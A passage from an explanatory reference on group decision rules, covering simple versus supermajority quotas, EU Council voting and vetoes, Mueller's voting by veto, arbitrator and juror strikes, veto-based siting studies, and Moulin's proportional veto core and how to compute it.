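McGann also has a general proof, which applies to people who must choose a quota without knowing what their interests or the status quo will be, and who want above all to avoid being stuck with a terrible outcome. In a group of 100, someone who wants to overturn an outcome needs 66 allies under a two-thirds rule and 50 under simple majority rule. Anyone who can find 66 allies can find 50, so anyone who can overturn an outcome under the two-thirds rule can also overturn it under simple majority rule. The worst outcome a person can get stuck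 with is therefore never worse under simple majority rule, and may be better.

The proof is correct, but it only covers how people escape bad outcomes, not how they get into them. The same 51 votes that could rescue a minority could also take away its rights. McGann argues that cycles, which other theorists regard as a defect, limit this danger. A winning coalition is never safe, because an excluded group can offer one of its members a better deal, so it is prudent not to treat anyone too badly. McGann points to the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Norway, whose parliaments decide by simple majority with few outside checks and have a reputation for compromise. These examples are suggestive, but proportional elections and the lack of a permanent majority may explain the compromise just as well.

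### The case for higher quotas

Defenders of supermajorities have a good reply to McGann when a minority is permanent, because his argument depends on shifting coalitions. In the community of 60 Reds and 40 Blues who disagree about everything, no Red will ever defect, so the instability of majority rule doesn't help the Blues. A two-thirds quota at least lets the Blues block new harms without any Red votes.

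Another reply is that losing something is often worse than not gaining it. People buy homes, train for jobs and sign contracts expecting the rules to stay roughly the same. Losing their homes to a runway would hurt the 40 residents more than never getting the runway would hurt 40 other people. The argument is plausible for property and settled rights, but much less so for people whom the current rules already treat badly.

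Supermajorities are also easier to defend if a group limits them to a few subjects. The group can agree on a list of basic rights, require two thirds to change the list and leave everything else to simple majorities. The quota then protects a status quo that people considered worth protecting. But it protects only the wording of a law, and courts and new technology can change the law's effects. McGann's example is a rule about who owns an employee's ideas. A rule that was fair when people spent their lives at one firm may be unfair when they change jobs every few years, and a blocking minority that profits from the old rule can keep it. High quotas also bind later generations, who did not agree to the list and may be unable to change it even if most of them want to.

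A blocking minority may even defend rules that its own members dislike. In laboratory experiments published in 1987, James Laing and Benjamin Slotznick found that people could rationally reject a change they wanted, because it would allow later changes they wanted much less.

### The Council of the European Union

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws, uses both qualified majorities and unanimity. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, about 80% of EU legislation passes by qualified majority, which has two conditions:

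- At least 55% of member states, or 15 of the 27, vote in favour.
- Those states represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

An abstention counts as a vote against. If the proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of member states rises to 72%, or 20 of them.

Opponents can block an ordinary proposal in the Council of the EU with 13 states, or with at least four states that have more than 35% of the EU's population. The four-state minimum stops the three largest countries from blocking proposals on their own. According to the population figures that the Council of the EU (2025) adopted, Germany has 18.47% of the population, France 15.18% and Italy 13.19%, a total of 46.84%. If only these three vote against a proposal, it passes, although the states in favour represent just over 53% of the population instead of 65%. A proposal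 also needs the support of 15 states, which protects small countries. Any 13 of the 18 least populous states can block a proposal, although all 18 together have only about 21% of the population.

Groups too small to block a proposal can still ask for more time. If the opponents reach 55% of what a blocking minority would need, the Council postpones the vote and looks for a compromise, according to the European history archive CVCE. By population, the threshold is about 19% of the EU total, so Germany and one or two small states are enough.

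The Council of the EU's *Unanimity* lists the subjects on which every state has a veto, including most foreign policy, the admission of new members, the harmonisation of indirect taxes and the EU's long-term budget. Foreign policy has caused the most trouble. Viktor Orbán, who governed Hungary for 16 years until April 2026, repeatedly blocked joint decisions to obtain concessions. In early 2026 he held up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, which EU leaders had already agreed, over an unrelated dispute about an oil pipeline. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, told Euronews (2026) that when 26 countries want something and one does not, the EU does what the one wants, and that this is "not really democracy".

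The dispute over vetoes continued after Orbán's defeat. In September, Liboreiro (2026) reported in *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* that eleven countries, including Germany, France, Spain and Sweden, had written to Kallas asking for fewer vetoes. They wanted governments to stop linking foreign policy votes to unrelated matters, to abstain instead of vetoing, and to explore moving to qualified majority voting where the treaties allow it. That move itself requires unanimity, so any state that wants to keep its veto can block the change. Foreign ministers discussed their working methods on 2 September 2026. According to the EEAS's *Informal meeting of Foreign Affairs Ministers (GYMNICH)* (2026), Kallas said afterwards that they should look more seriously at abstention, and announced no agreement to give up unanimity.

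Small states have often regarded the veto as their last defence against large ones, and none of the three Baltic states signed the letter. In *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholars Matthias Goldmann and Alberto Alemanno dispute this view, arguing that small states usually give in because they need goodwill on other matters, while large ones can insist on their interests. Their main example is Germany, which has blocked sanctions against Israeli politicians and restrictions on trade with Israeli settlements. They make a fair point that a formally equal veto can be more useful to powerful states. But it is hard to measure how much the veto helps small states, because it also discourages proposals from being made.

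What a unanimity rule protects depends on what happens when members fail to agree. The EU's sanctions on Russia expire unless all members renew them every six months, so any one state can end them. In September 2026, one day before the deadline, Slovakia demanded that two Russian oligarchs be removed from the list, and the members extended the sanctions by a week while they bargained (Kenyon 2026, *Slovakia Blocks EU Russia Sanctions Rollover*). If the sanctions had no expiry date, the same rule would protect them, because Slovakia would need the agreement of the other 26 members to lift them. The EU had already avoided this problem in December 2025, when it froze Russian central bank assets permanently under a treaty article that requires only a qualified majority. Goldmann and Alemanno cite this as a precedent for other measures.

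### Majority rule with a veto

The abstention that Kallas recommends lets a government express disagreement without stopping everyone else. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, analyse a general version of this idea. Under their rule, each voter can consent, dissent or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes. Every voter can still stop a proposal, as under unanimity, but voters with doubts can also vote no without vetoing it.

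The simplest model has three voters. A proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and each voter has private evidence that is right two thirds of the time. A voter may be sure to lose from the proposal even if it is good for the others, and only that voter knows this. Such voters veto the proposal under either rule, so both rules protect them equally. The rules can give different results only when all three voters want good proposals to pass and bad ones to fail.

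In that case, the group should adopt the proposal if at least two voters have favourable evidence. Majority rule with a veto produces this result because voters with favourable evidence consent and the others dissent. The group is right 74% of the time, by the calculation behind the jury theorem.

Voting well is much harder under unanimity. A voter with unfavourable evidence knows that a refusal changes the result only if the other two consent. But if they both consent, they probably both have favourable evidence, which outweighs one unfavourable piece. Voters with unfavourable evidence therefore shouldn't always refuse, but if they always consented, nobody's evidence would count. In equilibrium, where no voter can do better by voting differently, voters with unfavourable evidence consent about 32% of the time. The group is right only 65% of the time, or about 88% as often as with the veto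 rule.

Bouton and colleagues extend the result to groups of any size and evidence of any quality, provided that voters who share a goal are equally cautious about adopting a bad proposal. The best number of consents may be more or less than a simple majority, depending on the quality of the evidence.

One weakness of the theory is that it also allows an equilibrium in which nobody uses the option to dissent, so the outcome is the same as under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues considered this equilibrium less likely and tested the two rules in experiments. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016) reports that majority rule with a veto did better than unanimity and that participants voted roughly as the theory predicts.

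The advantage comes from pooling private evidence, so it should be smaller where voters can talk honestly before they vote. Bouton and colleagues say their case depends on limits to such communication, and they think international organisations have those limits. Diplomats have reasons to conceal what they know, but EU governments also negotiate for months before a vote, which probably narrows the gap between the two rules.

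The model also assumes that everyone with a special interest prefers the status quo. It therefore has no equivalent of the 30 residents who want lessons in their own language. The veto rule would help those residents no more than unanimity does. The model does not include bargaining over other issues either. Orbán could already have abstained on the loan to Ukraine, but he blocked it because the veto gave him leverage over the pipeline.

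## How does voting by veto work, and where is it used?

In voting by veto, each voter may strike one option off a list. Other options remain, so the group always reaches a decision. This is a smaller power than a veto under unanimity or under majority rule with a veto, where one veto stops the proposal and leaves the status quo in force.

The economist Dennis Mueller introduced the procedure in 1978 for choosing a public good, such as a park that everyone in a town will use and help to pay for. Ianovski and Kondratev describe how it works:

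1. Each of the *n* voters makes one proposal.
2. The group adds the status quo, which makes *n* + 1 options.
3. The group puts the voters in an order.
4. Each voter in turn strikes the remaining option that they like least.

The *n* voters strike *n* of the *n* + 1 options, so exactly one is left.

### What the procedure guarantees

No voter ends up with their worst option, even if everyone else likes it best. When a voter's turn comes, either someone has already struck that option or the voter can strike it.

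The procedure also rules out options that everyone agrees are inferior. Mueller subtitled the working paper *Voting by veto* "a voting procedure for obtaining Pareto optimal outcomes". Suppose every voter prefers *x* to *y* and strikes the worst option left on the list. Then nobody strikes *x* while *y* remains, so *y* cannot win. The one-vote veto rule lacks this property.

Mueller's voters also have a reason to make moderate proposals. Suppose three neighbours can dig a shared well that is worth 90 units more to them than it costs. Each proposes a way of dividing the cost, which gives these net gains:

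| Option | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's proposal | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Ben's proposal | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Cara's proposal | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If they strike in the order Ann, Ben, Cara, Ann strikes the status quo, Ben strikes Ann's proposal and Cara strikes Ben's. Cara's proposal wins, as it does in five of the six possible orders. Ben's proposal wins if the order is Ann, Cara, Ben. Ann's proposal, which asked for the most, never wins.

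Voting by veto protects a voter less than unanimity does. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben propose rival plans that would both leave Cara worse off than the status quo, and that both of them rank the status quo last. Cara can strike only one of the plans. Ann and Ben strike the status quo and Cara's proposal, so the other plan wins. Under unanimity, Cara could have kept the status quo. But that power also makes holdouts possible, whereas under voting by veto a voter can threaten only one option.

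### The order of striking

The order can decide the result. For example, with two voters and three options, the first voter might rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and the second *b*, *a*, *c*.

- If the first voter starts, they strike *c*. The second voter then strikes *a*, and *b* wins.
- If the second voter starts, they strike *c*. The first voter then strikes *b*, and *a* wins.

Whoever strikes second gets their favourite. Both voters want to be rid of *c*, and the one who starts uses up their only strike on it. (A voter who sees this coming can start by striking the other's favourite, which turns the advantage around.)

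The order of striking makes no difference if the two voters rank the options in reverse. If one ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* and the other *c*, *b*, *a*, one strikes *c*, the other strikes *a*, and *b* wins whoever starts. So the order matters when voters dislike the same option and each would rather someone else struck it.

The procedure is not anonymous, because the result can change if two voters swap places in the order. Drawing lots for the order gives everyone the same chance beforehand, but some voters still end up in better positions than others.

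The other limitation is that there must be exactly one more option than there are voters. If 100 people choose among three options, the first two strikes decide the outcome and the other 98 people never get a turn. If two people choose among seven options and strike one each, five options are left.

### Other numbers of voters and options

Hervé Moulin, who introduced the proportional veto core, also extended Mueller's procedure to any number of voters and options in 1981. The procedure is simplest when the voters can share the strikes equally. For example, two voters with seven options must strike six to leave one, so each strikes three.

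When the strikes don't divide equally among the voters, Moulin splits each option into *t* copies and gives each voter *r* strikes, each of which removes one copy. These numbers satisfy *rn* = *tm* − *g*, where *m* is the number of options, *n* is the number of voters, and *g* is the greatest common divisor of *m* and *n*. Moulin also requires *t* to be larger than *gn*. Voters strike copies of their least preferred remaining option until *g* copies are left, and every option with a surviving copy wins. If *g* is more than 1, the result may be a tie.

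In the example at the start, 60 people rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Here *g* is 1, and the formula gives each voter five strikes and makes 167 copies of each option. The 500 strikes remove all but one of the 501 copies. The 40 people have 200 strikes, enough to remove all 167 copies of *a*. Everyone prefers *b* to *c*, so the last copy belongs to *b*. If only 33 people ranked *a* last, their 165 strikes would be two short, and *a* would win. With 34 people, *a* would lose, which is the same threshold as under the one-vote veto rule.

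Moulin's extension removes the limit on numbers, but the order of striking still affects the result. For the two voters who rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *a*, *c*, each voter gets four strikes and each option has three copies. If they take turns, the voter who strikes second still gets their favourite.

Voting by veto also requires little of voters, who only name the worst option left when their turn comes and never submit a full ranking. According to Ianovski and Kondratev, Bouveret and colleagues, who generalised the procedure in 2017, were interested in it for this reason. They looked mainly for the order of strikes whose result comes closest to the Borda winner. This aim differs from Mueller's, since a Borda winner can be the last choice of many voters.

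### Choosing an arbitrator

An arbitrator is a private judge whose ruling usually binds both sides and is hard to appeal. The two sides cannot choose one by majority vote, because any disagreement produces a tie. Each side mainly needs to know that the arbitrator won't be somebody it thinks is biased, and striking names from a list can guarantee this.

In the United States, the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service supplies lists of arbitrators, usually with seven names, for disputes between employers and unions. If the labour contract doesn't say how to choose, the agency's regulations suggest that the two sides take turns striking names until one remains. With seven names, each side has three strikes, so the arbitrator is always among each side's top four choices. With six names, the side that starts would have three strikes and the other side two.

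The same regulations offer an alternative, in which each side numbers all the names in order of preference and the name with the lowest total wins. This is the Borda rule for two voters, and it protects each side less than taking turns to strike names. If the two sides rank the seven names in exactly opposite orders, striking leaves the middle name, but under the Borda rule every name has a total of 8, so each side's last choice ties with the middle name.

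Other bodies combine strikes and rankings. Under the arbitration rules of the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, an appointing authority sends both sides the same list of at least three names. Each side deletes the names it objects to and ranks the rest, and the authority appoints someone from the remaining names. The rules do not limit deletions, so the two sides can remove every name, in which case the authority appoints whomever it thinks suitable. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, avoids this in customer disputes before a single arbitrator by sending out ten names and letting each side strike up to four, so at least two remain. With this limit, a party may have to accept somebody it dislikes.

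Ianovski and Kondratev report that nearly every rule for selecting arbitrators picks a name that both sides rank in their top half, and that there is no other name that both sides prefer to it. Economists have compared several of these rules in laboratory experiments.

### Challenges to jurors

In American trials, each side can remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. These removals are called *peremptory challenges*. Challenges *for cause* require a reason that the judge accepts, such as a family tie to the defendant. Under Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, each side has 20 peremptory challenges in a case that carries the death penalty. In other felony cases the defence has ten and the government six, and for lesser offences each side has three.

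One way to use peremptory challenges in jury selection resembles voting by veto. In a felony case, the judge assembles 28 people who have survived the challenges for cause. If the defence strikes ten and the government strikes six others, 12 jurors remain, and each side has avoided the people it trusted least. Some judges instead seat 12 people first and call a replacement whenever a lawyer strikes one. This method can't guarantee the same result, because lawyers don't see the whole list in advance and can't know whether a replacement will be worse.

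Here too, the purpose is to make the outcome tolerable. A defendant who faces prison is more likely to accept the verdict as fair if the people they most feared were not on the jury. In felony cases, the rules deliberately give the defence more strikes than the prosecution.

In jury selection the options are people, and a veto that protects one party can exclude a minority. Prosecutors used peremptory challenges to keep black citizens off juries, often in trials of black defendants. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race, and it later extended the ban to defence lawyers and to strikes based on sex. The ban is hard to enforce, because a lawyer can usually think of another reason for the strike. England and Wales abolished peremptory challenges by a 1988 act, Canada did so in 2019 and Arizona in 2022. Like peremptory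 challenges, the Swiss citizenship votes let people exclude others without having to explain why.

### Wind farms in Catalonia

Strike lists and juror challenges bind the people who use them. Some researchers have proposed using vetoes in disputes over where to build things, but so far only as advice. *The Problem of Windfarm Location* (Gamboa and Munda, 2007) proposes a general framework for such decisions and illustrates it with a real conflict in western Catalonia.

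Companies wanted to build wind farms in the Serra del Tallat hills, near five small towns. *Tackling Local Conflicts Caused by Renewable Energy Sources* (Gamboa, Munda and Russi, 2005) describes the positions of those involved. Three town councils wanted the income, which they hoped would improve social services. The council of Senan did not want turbines surrounding the town and saw the forest as a chance to develop tourism. Residents of Montblanquet worried about noise, the view and the value of their land. A regional committee supported wind energy but objected that local people had no part in the planning.

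The researchers drew up 13 options and cut them to seven after discussions with the groups. Munda (2008), in *Searching for the "Social Compromise Solution"*, then used verbal grades to rate how each of ten groups regarded each option, and an algorithm to find groups with similar ratings. Senan's council, a campaign group for Senan, the Montblanquet residents and the regional committee formed one coalition. The councils of Vallbona de les Monges and Rocallaura, which wanted the wind farms, formed another. The other four groups, the Catalan government, the council of Els Omells and the two companies, stood alone. For each coalition, several rankings fitted the ratings equally well, so the table gives a range of positions.

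| Option | Turbines | Position for the four opponents | Position for the two councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both projects | 44 | 6–7 | 1–2 |
| Larger project only | 33 | 5–7 | 1–3 |
| Both projects, without turbines near towns | 26 | 3 | 2–5 |
| Both projects, with turbines moved away from towns | 24 | 2 | 2–5 |
| Smaller project, first version | 16 | 4–5 | 4–6 |
| Smaller project, final version | 11 | 4–6 | 5–7 |
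| No wind farm | 0 | 1 | 6–7 |

Across ten criteria, including jobs, noise, local income and avoided emissions, the two largest options ranked highest. Most of the groups could accept building both projects, but Munda gave the four opponents one veto, which eliminated building both. Munda concluded that only the two versions with turbines further from the towns were defensible on both technical and social grounds.

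The veto contributed less to the result than this suggests, because it removed only one option and Munda removed the rest by judgement. Munda describes Moulin's principle as giving any group with *x*% of the participants a veto over any set with less than *x*% of the options. The four opponents were 40% of the groups, and two options out of seven are 29%, so they should have had two vetoes. Munda's calculation rounds down and gives them one. With two, they would also have vetoed the larger project under most of their rankings. The two councils, with 20% of the groups, could have vetoed building nothing. That would have left the two adjusted versions and the two small projects, which is much closer to Munda's conclusion. Using an earlier method, Gamboa and colleagues had similarly found that some groups would veto the largest option and others would veto building nothing.

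A more basic problem is how to count the groups. Munda gave all ten equal weight, so a residents' association counted as much as the Catalan government. Senan's council and the campaign group for Senan had nearly the same position but counted separately, and the Montblanquet residents also took part in the regional committee. If each of these pairs had counted as one, the opponents would have been two groups out of eight and would have had no veto under Munda's method. Opponents could therefore gain vetoes by founding more associations. Munda acknowledges that allocating veto power is an ethical choice because it assigns weights to groups.

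The compromise was not tolerable to everyone either. Gerrsa, the company behind the smaller project, regarded both adjusted versions as extremely bad, but one group out of ten is too few for a veto. Gerrsa had refused to meet the researchers, so they presumably estimated its ratings themselves.

Munda (2009), in *A conflict analysis approach for illuminating distributional issues in sustainability policy*, describes the method as a way to make a conflict clearer to policy-makers and the public, and did not intend its result to be binding. It was probably most useful here as a warning that an option with the best technical scores and wide support would still meet united local opposition. A government that ignored such a warning could face years of protests and delay.

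### Spent nuclear fuel in California

Diaz-Maurin, Yu and Ewing (2021), in *Socio-technical multi-criteria evaluation of long-term spent nuclear fuel management strategies*, applied Munda's approach to the San Onofre power plant, 50 miles north of San Diego. The plant shut down in 2013 and stores about 1,600 metric tons of spent fuel, for which the United States has no permanent repository. Towns and Native American tribes have had little real power in negotiations over where the fuel should go, and states left out of the negotiations are more likely to block decisions or go to court. Diaz-Maurin and colleagues proposed vetoes to give these parties more influence and remove extreme options early.

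They compared five strategies over 100 years:

1. Move the fuel soon to a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.
2. Store it on site for some decades and then move it to a repository.
3. Move it to a temporary storage facility and later to a repository.
4. Move it to a temporary facility and leave it there indefinitely.
5. Leave it on site indefinitely.

Nine types of participant formed coalitions of four, three, one and one. Only the coalition of four had a veto. It vetoed indefinite on-site storage, the option it liked least, although that was the first choice of one participant type in a coalition of its own.

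Diaz-Maurin and colleagues also required four participants for one veto, more than Moulin's principle does. Under that principle, four of the nine participants (44%) can veto two of the five strategies, and three can veto one. The coalition of four would then also have vetoed the delayed move to a repository, and the coalition of three would have vetoed indefinite temporary storage. Only the first and third strategies would have survived, and these were also the top two in the ranking for all nine participants. The vetoes therefore remove either one strategy or three, depending on the rounding.

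The exercise was a simulation based on scientific papers, reports and news articles, and the researchers warned against using the results to make recommendations for San Onofre or any other site. A real application would need months or years of work with the people affected.

Diaz-Maurin and colleagues also point out that the fuel is already at San Onofre, so a veto of on-site storage would not move it. Another place would have to accept it, under arrangements that bind the state and federal governments. The U.S. Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 already lets a state veto a repository on its territory, but Congress can override the veto. Nevada vetoed Yucca Mountain in 2002, and Congress overrode it within months.

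## How can a group get veto power in proportion to its size?

The wind farm and nuclear fuel studies both rounded coalitions' shares of the vetoes differently from Moulin, whose 1981 definition leaves no choice about rounding. With *n* voters and *m* options, a coalition *T* with |*T*| members has an exact share of *m*|*T*|/*n* options. Its veto power, *v*(*T*), is the largest whole number strictly below that share:

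*v*(*T*) = ⌈*m*|*T*|/*n*⌉ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If 40 of 100 voters form a coalition and there are three options, their exact share is 1.2 options and they can veto one. With five options their share is exactly 2, but they can still veto only one, and they would need one more member to veto two.

Ianovski and Kondratev explain why simpler formulas don't work. Rounding a group's share down would let all the voters together veto every option. Rounding it down and then subtracting one would give a single voter no veto when there is one more option than voters, whereas Mueller's procedure lets every voter strike one option in that case.

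The table shows how many options a coalition can veto when there are 100 voters.

| Members | 2 options | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 49 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 51 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 67 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

With two options, the result is the same as under simple majority rule. With ten options and 100 voters, a majority of 51 can veto five and the other 49 can veto four, which leaves one. Under majority rule, the 51 could choose any of the ten.

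### When a coalition blocks an option

A coalition *T* *blocks* an option *c* if there is a set *B* of options that meets two conditions:

- Every member of *T* prefers every option in *B* to *c*.
- *T* has enough veto power to strike all the options outside *B*, so *m* − |*B*| is at most *v*(*T*).

Such a coalition could strike everything outside *B*, including *c*, and whatever won would then be better than *c* for all its members. The *proportional veto core* is the set of options that no coalition blocks. "Core" is a term from game theory for the outcomes that no coalition could improve on with its own power. (An early draft of Ianovski and Kondratev's paper has "less than" instead of "at most" in the second condition. This is a misprint, which the published version corrects.)

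Kizilkaya and Kempe prove in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) that the definition is equivalent to a simpler one without rounding. A coalition blocks *c* if the percentage of voters in it plus the percentage of options that all its members prefer to *c* is more than 100%. A small coalition can therefore block only options near the bottom of all its members' ballots, while a large one can block options higher up.

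This closes the gap in the one-vote veto rule. The 45 voters in the earlier example who ranked *d* and *e* as their bottom two now block both, because 45% of the voters prefer the same 60% of the options to either one.

### Two examples

In the example at the start of this reference, 60 people rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*.

- The 40 people prefer both other options to *a*. They are 40% of the voters and the two options are 66.7% of the list, a total of 106.7%, so they block *a*.
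- All 100 people prefer *b* to *c*, a total of 133.3%, so together they block *c*.
- Only the 60 prefer anything to *b*, and they prefer only *a*. The total is 93.3%, so *b* survives.

The core is therefore *b* alone.

Ianovski and Kondratev give an example in which larger coalitions matter, with four voters and five options:

- Voter 1 ranks them *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*.
- Voter 2 ranks them *b*, *e*, *c*, *d*, *a*.
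- Voter 3 ranks them *d*, *b*, *e*, *c*, *a*.
- Voter 4 ranks them *a*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *b*.

Here a coalition of *k* voters can veto *k* options.

| Option | Who blocks it | What they all prefer to it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Voter 1 (or 2, or 3) | *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* |
| *b* | Voter 4 | *a*, *c*, *d*, *e* |
| *d* | Voters 1 and 2 | *b*, *c*, *e* |
| *c* | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | *b*, *e* |
| *e* | Nobody | |

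Only *e* survives. One voter ranks it first, another second, another third and another fourth. Borda would tie *b* and *e* at 10 points each, although voter 4 ranks *b* last.

If a fifth voter joins with the ranking *c*, *a*, *d*, *b*, *e*, each voter's share of the electorate falls from 25% to 20%. The coalitions that used to block *b*, *c* and *d* now each come to exactly 100%, which is not enough to block them. Three voters still rank *a* last, so *a* remains out, but the core grows from one option to four even though none of the original voters changed their rankings.

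### How to test an option

Checking every coalition is impractical, because 100 voters can form about 10³⁰ of them. Kondratev and Nesterov's main criticism of the core was that nobody knew how to compute it efficiently. Ianovski and Kondratev solved this by turning it into a *maximum-flow* problem, which involves finding how much can pass through a network whose connections have limited capacity.

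The easiest version to follow uses a result in Peters (2023), *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion*. With *n* voters and *m* options, each voter gets *m* points to hand out *against* options, and each option can take at most *n* points, so there is just enough room for all the points. In the test for option *c*, voters may give points only to *c* and to options they like no better than *c*. If all the points can be handed out this way, *c* is in the core. Otherwise, some coalition blocks it.

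In the 60/40 example, each voter has three points and each option has room for 100.

- To test *a*, the 40 people who rank it last may give points only to *a*. They have 120 points, which do not fit.
- To test *c*, the 60 people who rank it last have 180 points for the same 100 places.
- To test *b*, those 60 people may use *b* and *c*, which have room for 200 points, and the other 40 may use all three options. The 40 put 100 points on *a* and their remaining 20 on *b* or *c*, so everything fits.

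The test works because it checks every coalition at once. Suppose *k* voters all prefer the options in *B* to *c*. Their *km* points must go to the other *m* − |*B*| options, which have room for *n*(*m* − |*B*|). The points don't fit if *km* > *n*(*m* − |*B*|). Dividing by *mn* and rearranging gives the blocking condition, that the coalition's percentage of the voters and *B*'s percentage of the options add up to more than 100%. Hall's theorem, a result about matchings, guarantees that the points fail to fit only when such a coalition exists.

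This can be treated as a flow problem in which points run from a source to the voters (*m* each), from each voter to the permitted options, and from each option to a final collecting point (at most *n* each). Standard algorithms find the largest flow, and *c* is in the core if that flow equals *mn*. Ianovski and Kondratev's version has slightly different capacities and leaves *c* out of the network. Computing the whole core takes time proportional to *m* times the cube of the larger of *n* and *m*. A computer can do this easily for hundreds of voters, but it would be tedious by hand.

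### Why one option always survives

If coalitions had too much veto power, they could between them block everything. Moulin proved that this never happens with proportional veto power. There is a short proof that also provides a way to pick a winner, a voting rule that Ianovski and Kondratev call *veto by consumption*. In their description the voters eat the options, starting from the bottom of their ballots. The same process in terms of points is:

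1. All the voters begin giving points to their last choice at the same time, at a rate of one point per minute.
2. An option is out when it has *n* points, and its voters move on to the worst option they have left.
3. After *m* minutes the points run out. The last option to fill up wins, and options that fill up together at the end tie.

In the 60/40 example, the 60 people fill *c* after 1 minute 40 seconds and then move on to *b*. The 40 people fill *a* after 2 minutes 30 seconds, when *b* has 50 points. All 100 people then fill *b* in another 30 seconds, and *b* wins because it fills last.

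The winner is always in the core. Each voter gives points to their least-liked option that still has room, so while the eventual winner has room, no voter gives a point to anything they like better. By the end, every voter has given all their points to options they like no better than the winner, which is what the test requires. Some option has to fill up last, so the core always contains at least one option.

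### Why coalitions cannot have more power

Moulin showed that coalitions cannot be given more vetoes to protect minorities more strongly, because every option could then be blocked. In the example with four voters and five options, two voters can veto two options. If they could veto three, voters 1 and 2 could block *a*, *b* and *c* by ranking them last, and voters 3 and 4 could block *c*, *d* and *e* in the same way, which would leave no option to choose.

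The groups do not need to be separate for this to happen. Three of the four voters can veto three options. Suppose that they could veto four, and that the rankings are:

- *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*
- *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, *e*
- *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*, *e*
- *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *e*

Three voters could then block any option by agreeing on a single better one. Three prefer *d* to *a*, three prefer *a* to *b*, three prefer *b* to *c*, and three prefer *c* to *d*. Everyone prefers *a* to *e*, so every option is again blocked. This is a majority cycle, the same problem that arises under majority rule. Rotating the rankings in the same way works for coalitions of every size.

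Giving coalitions less veto power can only add options to the core. The proportional veto core is therefore the smallest core that is never empty, among those where veto power depends only on a coalition's size.

A coalition's members must also prefer the *same* options to the one they block. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that a stronger core, in which each member only has to prefer *enough* options, can be empty. Suppose that one voter ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Each can veto their last choice, which removes *a* and *c*. Under the stronger definition they would also jointly veto *b*, leaving no options, because each prefers one option to *b*, even though the first voter prefers *a* and the second prefers *c*. Moulin's definition keeps *b*, which seems the obvious compromise.

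### Taking turns to strike

Moulin chose from the core using the extended form of voting by veto described earlier, in which voters take turns striking copies of the options. Ianovski and Kondratev call the strikes *veto tokens*. The outcome is always in the core, for much the same reason as with veto by consumption. If a copy of an option survives to the end and some coalition could block that option, its members must have spent all their tokens on options outside *B*. But they have enough tokens to remove every copy of those options, so the copy could not have survived.

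Conversely, Ianovski and Kondratev prove that every option in the core wins, possibly in a tie, under some order of the tokens. The core is therefore the set of all results that the different orders of striking can produce, which explains how it can be anonymous when the procedure is not.

One of their examples has three voters with the rankings *c*, *a*, *b*; *a*, *b*, *c*; and *b*, *a*, *c*. There are ten copies of each option, and each voter has nine tokens and uses them all in one turn. If they go in the order listed, the first voter strikes nine copies of *b*, the second strikes nine copies of *c*, and the third strikes the last copy of *c* and eight copies of *a*. Two copies of *a* and one of *b* remain, so *a* and *b* tie. If the third voter goes first, then the first voter, then the second, only copies of *a* remain, and *a* wins alone.

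Veto by consumption avoids this problem because everyone acts at the same time. Suppose two voters rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *a*, *c*. Both start by giving points to *c*, which they fill in one minute. They then fill *b* and *a* simultaneously, so *a* and *b* tie. Under turn-taking, the voter who strikes second would get their favourite. A tie is the right answer because the two voters have exactly opposite preferences between *a* and *b*.

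A group can also choose what to reject by reversing every ballot and holding an ordinary proportional election. Peters proves that an option is in the core exactly when all the other options would form a proportional committee under the reversed ballots. In the 60/40 example, the reversed ballots are 60 for *c*, *b*, *a* and 40 for *a*, *c*, *b*, and two options must be rejected. Under the single transferable vote, a proportional system used in Ireland, an option needs 34 of the 100 votes to take one of two places. Both *c* and *a* have enough at the first count, so *b* remains.

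### How many options survive

In the first two examples the core contained a single option, but this is unusual. Ianovski and Kondratev generated 1,000 random elections for each of many combinations of numbers of voters and options, with every ranking equally likely for every voter. The table gives the average percentage of options that were in the core.

| Voters | 3 options | 10 options | 11 options | 100 options | 101 options |
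|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 20% | 17% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 51% | 71% | 36% | 37% | 34% |
| 100 | 53% | 58% | 57% | 73% | 37% |

The core is largest when there are as many options as voters, because each voter's exact share is then one option, which gives them no veto power. Adding one more option gives every voter a veto. With 100 voters, going from 100 options to 101 cuts the core from about 73 options to about 37.

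In random elections with a fixed number of options, the average size of the core approaches half the options as the number of voters grows. This is because any coalition of more than *n*/*m* voters who rank an option last can block it. When there are many voters, the number who rank a given option last is about equally likely to be just above or just below *n*/*m*.

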